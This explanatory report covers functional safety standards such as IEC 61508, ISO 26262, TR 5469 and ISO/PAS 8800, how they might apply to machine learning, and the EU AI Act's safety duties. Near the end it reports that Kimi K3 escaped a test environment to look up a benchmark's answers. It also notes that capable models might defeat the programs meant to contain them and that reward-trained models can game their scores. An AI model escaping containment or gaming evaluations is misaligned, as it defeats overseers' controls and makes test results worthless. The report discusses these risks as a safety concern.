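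0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set the following limits for functions that have to act less than about once a year.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 demand in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 demand in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

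The tank's function therefore needs SIL 3. Functions that act more often or continuously have a separate table based on dangerous failures per hour.

Engineers can also share the work between several protections. If the tank has a mechanical relief valve that fails on one demand in ten, the electronic function may fail on 0.005 of demands, because

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005

This reduces the electronic function to SIL 2. The multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently. The IEC draft therefore requires them to work in different ways, use different types of equipment and share no part whose failure could disable both, unless an analysis shows that they are independent enough.

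The answer is only as reliable as the two rates used to calculate it. Regulators, companies or industry bodies choose the tolerable rate, and the methods for setting a SIL are in informative annexes. A company that wanted a cheaper system could assume that dangerous demands were very rare. To limit this, the draft bars a company from claiming that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less than about once in 11 years (0.00001 times an hour), unless that system is also built to the safety standard. If control failures cause the pressure rises, the tank's rate of once in ten years is close to the most optimistic figure its owner could use.

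### From a requirement to its test

A SIL belongs to a particular safety function, not to the whole plant. Engineers write a safety requirements specification, which sets out what triggers each function, what it must do, how quickly, and how often staff must test it. They derive the hardware and software requirements from this document. Intertek's *Understanding the IEC 61508 Lifecycle Part 3* (2026) describes the clear link that the standard expects from the hazard, through the required risk reduction and the safety function, to the specification and the design. Engineers call this traceability. For the tank, the records might look like this:

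| Step | What the engineers record | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The outlet valve closes by mistake, pressure rises and the tank explodes | Specialists review the analysis |
| Risk reduction | Protection may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000 | Someone recalculates it from the two rates |
| Safety function | Close the inlet valve when pressure passes a set limit, at SIL 3 | Reviewers confirm that it covers the hazard |
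| Software requirement | Act within half a second of a high reading; go to a safe state if the reading is invalid | Reviewers compare it with the safety function |
| Detailed design | The sensor, input channel and valve output that the program uses | Programmers test each module, then the modules together |
| Finished system | The function as installed in the plant | Testers simulate high pressure and time the valve |

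Verification compares the result of each phase with that phase's objectives, while validation compares the finished system with the original safety requirements. The IEC draft calls for a validation plan that refers to each of those requirements and sets pass and fail criteria. Because the plan is based on the requirements, engineers can write it before they know how well the system performs. This makes it much harder to choose a tolerance that fits the test result than it is under NIST's framework.

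Traceability lets an engineer look up which hazard has lost its protection when a test fails, and lets a reviewer see which hazards have no test. For the medicine app, the list of hazards would need an entry for a parent who receives the adult dose for a two-year-old. Someone would have to choose a safety function, such as withholding every dose until the parent has entered the child's weight, and decide how often it may fail. If the model developer and the app firm each assumed the other was handling this, the entry would have no safety function or test beside it.

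The method can't help with hazards that nobody listed. It also assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do, which is difficult for models that learn their behaviour from data.

### What the SIL changes in daily work

A higher SIL requires stricter methods as well as a lower failure rate. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 function can use a single valve and a single controller, but it needs two pressure sensors because the proposed type doesn't behave predictably enough when it fails.

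The tables of methods use their own scale of obligation. Engineers must use a "mandatory" method, but they may leave out a "highly recommended" one if they explain why. "Highly recommended" is therefore firmer than an ordinary "should" but weaker than a "shall". For example, systematic checks for error-prone programming constructs are highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 but carry no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2.

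Some manufacturers build these rules into their tools. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, supplies programming software that will not load a program onto the controller if the program breaks certain rules for its safety integrity level (SIL). This check works even if the programmer has never read the standard.

The SIL also determines how often staff must test equipment once the plant is running. A valve that moves only in an emergency can seize up without anyone noticing. For a single device with hidden dangerous failures at a rate of λ a year, tested every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

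λT / 2

If λ is 0.001, yearly testing gives a probability of 0.0005, which exactly meets the tank's requirement. If the plant tests every two years to save money, the probability doubles to 0.001 and the function no longer meets SIL 3, even though the equipment is unchanged. Operators have to record the failures they find and use them to recalculate the probability. If the equipment is less reliable than the designers assumed, operators must test it more often, improve it or replace it.

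A change to the system begins with a written request that names the hazards it might affect. The IEC draft requires an analysis of the change's impact, and the company may authorise the change only on the basis of the results. If the change affects functional safety, engineers go back to the appropriate phase and repeat everything after it. They may have to return to the hazard analysis even for a new pressure limit. Under China's standard for generative AI, by contrast, the provider decides which updates need a new assessment. The IEC draft also requires a similar impact analysis, which includes nearby equipment, before anyone dismantles the system.

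### A separate standard that reaches every stage

IEC 61508 is a separate safety document, and companies often employ functional safety specialists to apply it. The standard also separates the protective system from the ordinary control system. If the two aren't independent, the control system counts as safety-related and must meet the standard too.

Despite this separation, safety work extends beyond one stage or department. The specialists' analysis becomes part of the specification that hardware designers and programmers work from, much as Leveson recommends. Maintenance staff get a test schedule based on the same analysis. The company must name the people and departments responsible for each phase and ensure they are competent, so someone is accountable for each hazard even when several teams have to deal with it. Advocates of a separate safety standard and advocates of safety at every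 stage could both cite IEC 61508 in support.

### Where 34 failures began

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), provides some direct evidence for rules at the early stages. HSE traced 34 incidents to the stage at which the main cause arose. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the main cause of 44 percent. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent.

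This matters because a test normally compares a system with its specification. If the specification leaves out a dangerous situation, the system can pass every test and still fail when that situation arises. Better programming doesn't help either, because the programmers would be implementing the same flawed specification. Someone has to question the specification itself, preferably before anyone builds from it. The 20 percent from later changes likewise supports the standard's strict change control.

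Unlike Leveson's estimate about early design decisions, HSE's figures count actual failures. But 44 percent of 34 is only 15 incidents. Even if HSE had drawn them at random, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 34) ≈ 0.17

so the true share could be anywhere from about 27 to 61 percent. The lead over design and implementation is more solid, at 15 incidents to five. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in 24.

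The incidents weren't a random sample. To raise awareness, HSE chose cases that straightforward precautions could have prevented, which may favour specification errors. Choosing a single main cause also takes judgement, and with hindsight an investigator can describe almost any accident as something the specification should have covered. The analysis dates from the 1995 edition, three years before IEC 61508, so it shows where problems arose but not whether the standard prevents them. HSE maintains that the findings remain valid despite advances in technology. The study is good evidence that specification deserves as much scrutiny as testing, but the 44 percent figure shouldn't be applied to other industries, let alone to AI.

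### Assessors who are further away as the risk rises

IEC 61508 requires someone independent to judge whether the system is safe enough and whether the engineers have followed the standard. In the IEC draft, how independent the assessor must be during design and construction depends on the safety integrity level (SIL) and on how new or complex the system is.

| SIL | Familiar, simpler design | New or complex design |
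|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

For the other phases, how independent the assessor should be depends on the possible harm. If an accident could kill very many people, the assessor should be an independent organisation, while an independent person is enough for minor injuries. These levels are "highly recommended", so a company that uses a less independent assessor should record its reasons. A unit within the same company can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the development team.

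The assessor must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information. At least one assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which for the tank means before anyone fills it. The assessor then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. NIST's framework, by comparison, doesn't require assessors to be more independent as the danger increases.

According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), people often mistake the functional safety assessment for a final audit, but the standard calls for several assessments during the system's life. Many companies discover late in a project that their assessors aren't independent enough, sometimes because they have been working inside the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in the problem, but its account of the rules matches the IEC draft.

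IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical plants and similar industries, requires less early assessment than the HSE findings would suggest. According to Lundteigen, of its five possible assessments, only the one before start-up and the regular ones during operation are compulsory. The two during design are optional, although they are the best opportunity to catch a bad specification cheaply. An assessment usually involves a few days' preparation and a one- or two-day visit, during which the assessors spot-check the main documents. This can reveal a missing hazard analysis, but the assessors could easily overlook a subtle mistake in an otherwise good one.

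The standard imposes no penalty for rejection. In many industries, though, a company that cannot show the authorities that its systems are safe is not allowed to sell the product or may have to stop operating. Where no such rule applies, an assessor's power to stop a project depends on the company.

### How the car standard differs

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to the electronics in road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose a level based on how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fault that turns the steering wheel sharply at motorway speed would be ASIL D because it could be fatal, people often drive at that speed, and the driver could do very little about it.

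A fixed table converts the three ratings into a level, so a carmaker, unlike the tank's owner, doesn't choose a tolerable accident rate. The carmaker still rates the factors itself, and can reach a lower level by being optimistic about how drivers will react. The duties that follow are similar to those in IEC 61508, from hazard analysis to production, operation and disposal. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may work for the same carmaker.

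### Cost, paperwork and the evidence on software

Applying IEC 61508 takes a lot of documentation. An informative annex in the IEC draft suggests more than 70 kinds of document, including plans, specifications, test reports and logs. A small project can combine many of them, and manufacturers reduce the work by reusing one manual of approved methods for every delivery. The work is still heavy, and an engineer who has to complete dozens of forms may start to treat the hazard analysis as just another form.

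The cost also rises with the SIL, which gives companies a reason to argue for a lower one. Crediting the tank's relief valve reduced the electronic function from SIL 3 to SIL 2. For a familiar design, it also meant that one independent person could do the assessment, instead of an independent department. These changes are reasonable if the relief valve works nine times out of ten. If that estimate is too optimistic, it has weakened both the system and the assessment of it.

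The most serious objection concerns software. Engineers can estimate from past failures how quickly hardware wears out. Software doesn't wear out; it fails because someone made a mistake, and it fails the same way whenever the triggering conditions occur. The IEC draft states that engineers can quantify only hardware reliability and must use judgement for faults in specification, design and software. "SIL 3 software" is therefore software that programmers wrote using the methods for SIL 3, and nobody has shown by measurement that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

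Testing can partly fill this gap. To be 95 percent confident that a function fails on no more than 0.0005 of demands, testers would need about 6,000 realistic demands without a failure. For the tank, that would take 60,000 years of normal operation. A computer could simulate 6,000 pressure rises in far less time. But the simulation would leave out any kind of rise that nobody thought of, and the specification may leave it out too.

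The prescribed methods are still useful. Reviews, simple program structures and automated checks do find mistakes, and it makes sense to require more of them where a failure would kill people. But there is no good evidence that a particular set of methods produces a particular failure rate. To get it, researchers would have to compare software built to different SILs over many years of use, and manufacturers often struggle to get reliable failure data from their customers. According to Lundteigen, the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of use in at least ten applications before a manufacturer treats a device as proven. With 1,000 devices in service, that takes about three and a half years, and a single software update can invalidate the data.

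## Functional safety standards applied to machine learning

IEC 61508 links every hazard to a written requirement and every requirement to a test. Machine learning removes most of the written requirement. A pressure controller's specification states when the valve should close, but a model learns to recognise stop signs from thousands of labelled photographs, and nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like from every angle and in all weathers. The main international text on the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

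### What training breaks

In a trained model, the training data take the place of a specification. If a car misses a stop sign behind a branch, an engineer can't look up which requirement the model violated, and can only guess that the training set had too few photographs of obscured signs. TR 5469 warns that a model can't learn what is missing from its data and may learn imperfectly what the data contain.

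Safety fixes to a neural network can interfere with each other because the network stores what it has learned in one shared set of parameters. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually keep protections separate so that they can test each one alone. Adding photographs of snow-covered signs to the training data and retraining the model may make it worse at recognising signs in the rain. Performance can fall even without retraining, for example when a garage replaces a car's camera with a different type.

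Functional safety engineers are used to random hardware failures and to human mistakes in specifications, designs and code. A model can misread a stop sign because of a sticker on it, even when the hardware is sound and the code does what the programmers intended. Car engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the component works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Programmers have no faulty line of code to fix. The model may also give its wrong answer a high confidence score, which makes the score a poor way to detect errors.

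### What TR 5469 offers, and its successor

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can build and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only some of the requirements, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III, even if the software library that runs them is in Class I.

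The scheme also grades how closely the AI is involved in safety. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C the AI is outside the safety system but can affect safety indirectly, for instance by changing how often the system has to act. At level D, separation keeps the AI from affecting safety. Class III technology has no accepted solution at levels A to C. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D.

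The advice on data starts from the hazard analysis. For each dangerous scenario, engineers check that the data include it, that the test data cover its reasonable variations, and that the examples are numerous and diverse enough. They also check that small changes to an input don't change the result. They keep training and test data apart, possibly by having a separate team do the testing. After launch, they turn reported incidents into new tests.

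All this is optional, because an ISO/IEC technical report is entirely informative. The two organisations are working on a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain normative text. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for the first part from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project was started because those standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The series was still in draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was at the committee stage when comments closed on April 11.

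### From missed stop signs to photographs

Carmakers already have requirements for AI safety in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the car standard ISO 26262 to AI. The requirements are "shall" statements in the main clauses, and all eight annexes are informative. The document leaves hazard analysis to the existing car standards. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk, so each carmaker has to build its own argument that its system is safe.

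*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for a camera that detects stop signs. The carmaker first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. The engineers use that figure, along with the car's speed and braking distance, to derive a requirement that the model detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, and a third requires the model to place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers then combine all three into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90.

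Something can get lost at each step. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, enough time for a camera taking 30 frames a second to record about 170 frames. If errors were scattered at random, a 5 percent miss rate would hardly matter, because the car would have many other chances to see a stop sign. But mud on a sign can spoil every frame. A model that detected 95 signs in all their frames and five signs in none would also score 95 percent, and a car relying on it would drive past one stop sign in 20. The combined score makes this harder to notice, much as the Chinese standard's overall 90 percent mark can hide complete failure on a few risks.

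ISO/PAS 8800 is at its strictest on data. The carmaker must analyse how gaps in the data could make the car unsafe, set requirements to prevent or offset them, and trace each one to a safety requirement. In the example, the data must include every workable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins lists three or four grades of each, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

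combinations. With 43 types of sign, a single photograph of each combination would take 74,304 photographs, less any impossible ones. The team has about 52,000. It fills some of the gaps with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and checking a random sample of the results. That is a sensible fix, but the safety argument now depends partly on how well another model imitates rain.

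People who didn't develop the model assemble the final test data and include cases that human drivers find hard, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. Every test needs a pass mark. If the model meets its requirements only in some conditions, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car.

### A safety case for a learned component

The example closely resembles an earlier method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The six stages of AMLAS are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers build the argument while they develop the model, so they can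 still change the design if they find a gap in the evidence.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that it produces 34 pieces of evidence. That is a lot of work for one component, and an engineer could produce all 34 without asking whether the argument holds. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) partly addresses this problem with "defeaters", standard reasons for doubting an argument. The defeaters were tried out at two workshops with defence officials and outside experts.

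| Stage | TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Match the data to each scenario in the hazard analysis | Analyse the data for dangerous gaps; trace data requirements to safety requirements | Set data requirements and show that the data meet them |
| Training | Guard against models that fit only their training data | Justify the choice of technology; evaluate the model on separate data | Record and justify development decisions |
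| Evaluation | Combine simulation with physical tests | Set a pass mark for each test; test the component and the whole system | Test on data that the developers haven't used |
| Operation | Monitor the system and learn from incidents | Plan safety measures for use, including approval of retrained models | Show that the model is still safe once installed |
| Force | Informative | Normative main clauses, informative annexes | Guidance only |

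ISO may soon reorganise its document on cars. In February 2026 it registered proposals for a first part on definitions and a second on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

### Why 6,000 tests may not be enough

Suppose that engineers replace the tank's safety function, which may fail on at most 0.0005 of demands, with a trained model. The formula that set the size of the medicine app's test also gives the number of failure-free trials that the model needs for 95 percent confidence:

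n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995) ≈ 5,990

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 9,500 trials, and one that allows two needs about 12,600. A model with a true rate of 0.0001, five times better than required, would still fail the 5,990-trial test, which allows no failures, about 45 percent of the time. The result covers only the version tested, so a company that retrains every month would need about 72,000 trials a year unless it could show that some of the earlier evidence still applied.

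Computers can easily run that many trials, but making the trials independent is much harder. At about 170 frames per sign, 6,000 frames of video might show only 35 stop signs. If a model that fails on a sign tends to fail in every frame showing it, the video provides little more evidence than 35 independent trials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 8 percent. The trials also lose their independence if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same test.

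The hardest condition is that the trials represent real use. In the medicine app, suppose one parent in 100 gives the child's weight in pounds, and the model gives a dangerous dose in a tenth of those cases. Its overall failure rate is 0.001, twice the limit. A test of 6,000 questions that matched real use would include 60 weights in pounds, and the model would get through all of them with probability

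0.9^60 ≈ 0.002

But the pharmacists who write the questions probably think in kilograms. If only six of their 6,000 questions used pounds, the same model would pass about 53% of the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If none did, it would pass every time, however many kilogram questions they added.

Testers can't draw a random sample of questions that parents haven't asked yet. Records from a similar app would help, but its users may differ, and people change what they ask as they learn what an app can do. Hawkins's example has the same problem, because the photographs come from German roads and the car will drive in Britain. Testers can deliberately include more of the rare, dangerous cases, as TR 5469 suggests. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of failures in such a test no longer estimates the share in use. To correct for this, testers would need to know how common each case is in use.

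### Surrounding the model with something simpler

Because of these problems, engineers often avoid relying on the model for safety. They treat its output as a suggestion and surround the model with a simpler component that they can check by ordinary means. This component may block the model's output, hand control to a backup or keep the output within fixed limits. In TR 5469's terms, the model moves from level A to level C or D, and the simpler component becomes the safety function.

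For the medicine app, the simpler component could be a fixed dose limit. Suppose a pharmacist sets the limit for a single dose of paracetamol at 15 milligrams per kilogram. For a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms, that is

15 × 12 = 180 milligrams

The parent enters the weight in a form, and a short program calculates the limit. If the model suggests an adult dose of 1,000 milligrams, the program blocks it and refers the parent to a pharmacist. This program has a complete specification. A tester can try every weight in the permitted range, and retraining the model doesn't change the result.

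The limit works only if the program checks every dose. If the model writes "give her two of your tablets" in ordinary text, the program has no number to compare with the limit, so the app must allow the model to give doses only in a field that the program checks. The program also needs the child's correct weight. If a parent enters 26 pounds as 26 kilograms, the limit becomes 390 milligrams, more than twice the correct one. To catch such errors, the form can ask for the unit and check the weight against the child's age. A limit on single doses doesn't prevent a parent from giving them too often or detect that a child needs a doctor.

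TR 5469 points out that if fixed limits are too simple, the system's behaviour may come to mimic them and lose the benefit of the AI. That is a drawback for a self-driving car, which has to respond to thousands of situations. For the medicine app it is arguably an advantage, because once the firm has a reliable formula, the program can work out the dose itself and use the model only to interpret the question and explain the answer.

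The firm would also have to consider IEC 62304, which covers the life cycle of medical software, and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. Whether they apply depends largely on what the firm says its app is for and where the app is sold, but a tool that calculates a child's dose is much closer to a medical device than a general chat model is.

### Can the method cope with open-ended use?

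Researchers and officials have started to apply parts of this approach to large language models, mostly parts that don't depend on a measured failure rate. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA, a method Leveson co-developed, to a published scenario about controlling an untrustworthy AI agent. An analyst using STPA maps who or what controls each part of a system, then looks for commands and missing feedback that could cause harm. Mylius concluded that the method can reveal causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show that the method would have prevented a real incident.

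Several of the York researchers behind AMLAS have also widened their approach. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case for the whole system in its setting, whether the AI is a narrow component or a general-purpose model. The safety case addresses the dangerous abilities of the most advanced models as one part of its argument.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls on developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, notes that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. A developer can adopt this part of functional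 safety without knowing how often its model fails.

The argument for going further is that most of the discipline doesn't depend on the technology. An AI company can list hazards, give each one an owner and a test, bring in assessors from outside the team, and repeat the analysis after every important change. HSE's study of control failures suggests that much of the benefit comes from questioning the specification early. AI companies have less of a specification to question, which seems a reason to spend more time analyzing hazards.

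The first argument against applying functional safety standards to general chat models is that their uses are too varied to analyze fully. Engineers can list the ways pressure might rise in a tank because they know what the tank is for. TR 5469 likewise calls for engineers to set the limits of use as precisely as possible, then match the data to each hazard within them. But people ask a general chat model about medicines, contracts, explosives and their marriages. No team could list every hazard, and there is no fixed pattern of use from which to draw a representative sample. Some users will also deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail.

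AMLAS also does not cover every training method. It is for models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). A tester can check whether a photograph contains a stop sign, but experts would disagree about the right answer for much of what a chat model writes. Models that learn from rewards can also find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted.

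Surrounding a model with a simpler component becomes less dependable as the model gets more capable. Unlike a pressure vessel, which doesn't act to bypass its relief valve, a model that can find and exploit software flaws might defeat the program meant to contain it. The two protections then wouldn't be independent, so engineers couldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, which shows that this is a practical concern.

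These objections are much stronger against a claim that a general model is safe for every use than against a claim about the medicine app, because the app's firm can restrict the questions it answers, list the ways a dose could go wrong and put a checked limit around the model. The model's developer can't do that analysis for every customer, but it could still follow the ISO/PAS 8800 rule on reporting known weaknesses to whoever builds the rest of the system. If the developer's tests showed that the model confuses pounds with kilograms, the app firm would learn of the error before a parent discovered it.

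## Both structures in the EU AI Act, and US state laws

The European Union's AI Act will legally require that kind of warning in some cases, but not before December 2027. The Act, which became law in August 2024, contains both structures. Its rules for high-risk systems set safety duties for design, data, testing and use. For the most capable general-purpose models, it relies on a code of practice with a separate chapter on safety and security. California, New York and Illinois use only the separate structure, requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

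The Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked.

### Duties at every stage for high-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and policing, with some exceptions. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

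Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. The provider has to look for hazards in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and update its risk assessment with what it learns once people are using the system. It must first try to remove or reduce each hazard through design, then control what remains, and inform users. This is the order Leveson recommends. The provider also has to consider whether the system is likely to harm children.

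The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined. Unlike a firm using NIST's framework, it therefore can't adjust its risk tolerance to fit the results. But it still chooses the thresholds and makes the first judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Articles 11 to 15 cover technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system that covers all of these and specifies which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often.

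The code of practice for general-purpose models covers nearly as many stages, even though it puts safety in a separate chapter.

| Stage | High-risk systems | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Find foreseeable hazards and remove them by design where feasible | Write a safety and security framework; define levels of risk |
| Data selection | Use relevant, representative data; look for gaps and bias | No fixed duty; filtering the data is one suggested safeguard |
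| Training | Follow the test procedures in the quality management system | Run lighter evaluations at points set in advance; protect the weights |
| Evaluation | Test against thresholds set beforehand | Do a full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators |
| Deployment | Complete a conformity assessment; state the system's accuracy in its instructions | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; send a report to the regulator |
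| Operation | Keep logs, allow human oversight, monitor, report serious incidents | Monitor the model; report serious incidents |
| Change | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Update the report |
| Retirement | Mainly keep records | Mainly keep records |

### Waiting for the standards

The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data. Like the OECD principles, this wording doesn't tell an engineer exactly what to achieve, and the ISO/IEC drafting rules would not allow it in a requirement. The legislators left the detail to technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU lists one of these standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator who thinks the company broke the law has to show why. A company may ignore the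 standard, but then it has to prove its compliance some other way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption.

The standards were due in 2025, but the first draft released for public comment, on quality management, came out only in October of that year. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation gives the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national regulators. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, written after the vote but before the law was published, describes work on the standards as ongoing.

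Finished standards may not specify how accurate a system has to be. The same standards have to cover both a recruitment tool and an insulin pump, so they are more likely to describe how to choose and justify a threshold than to set one. Such standards would still let an assessor reject a threshold that the provider chose without a proper analysis.

### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
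|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
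| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The first high-risk date was delayed sixteen months from August 2, 2026, and the second twelve months from August 2, 2027. As a result, the rules that spread safety over the lifecycle are not yet in force, while the Act's separate safety rules for powerful models are. This doesn't show that a separate structure works better, because the code of practice applies to a handful of large companies and took less than a year to write, whereas the high-risk standards have to suit thousands of firms in very different industries.

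The postponement will leave some systems outside the high-risk rules even after the rules start. The Omnibus exempts systems already on the market by then, including new units of the same model, until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a system in July 2028 instead of September could therefore avoid the duties for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

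The Omnibus also changes where some of the duties appear. It requires the Commission to write the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. A designer of industrial presses will then find the rules on AI in the same law as the rules on guards and emergency stops, much as Leveson recommends. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, but the Commission may limit particular duties where medical device law gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases.

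One rule that can apply to training is already in force. Since December 2, 2026, a company may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the banned sexual images unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union gives examples from several stages: cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The company can choose among them, but they have to work, and the EU expects it to correct misuse that people report. This rule may be a better test of a lifecycle duty than the postponed rules, because a regulator can check the safeguards by trying to generate the images.

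### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

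The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten commitments, applies only to those with systemic risk.

A developer first writes a safety and security framework, much like the company policies that METR compared. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer defines measurable levels of risk and explains which it would accept. The developer must also look for other systemic risks.

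The framework also has to describe who is responsible for managing risk. According to DG CNECT, managers must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. Safety researchers can't test a company's models properly without time on its chips.

During training, the developer runs lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as a certain amount of computing. This matters because a company that tests only finished models may already have used a dangerous one internally. Before release, the developer does a full assessment, normally with outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

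The chapter then allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the signatory determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk and assess it again, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic had signed the Code before February 2026, when it dropped its own promise to stop, so this condition still applied to it. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to what the regulator will tolerate.

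By the time it releases a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains the developer's tests, its safeguards and why it decided to proceed. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. The AI Office sees the full framework and release report, but the public may get only summaries.

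The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which was possible because that chapter is separate. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in another way that it meets them.

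Signing a code of practice gives a developer less legal protection than following a European standard. In the Omnibus, the European Union describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption of conformity. A developer may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but the AI Office can still find that the developer broke the law.

### The first months of enforcement

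For the first year, nobody could fine a developer for ignoring Article 55. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

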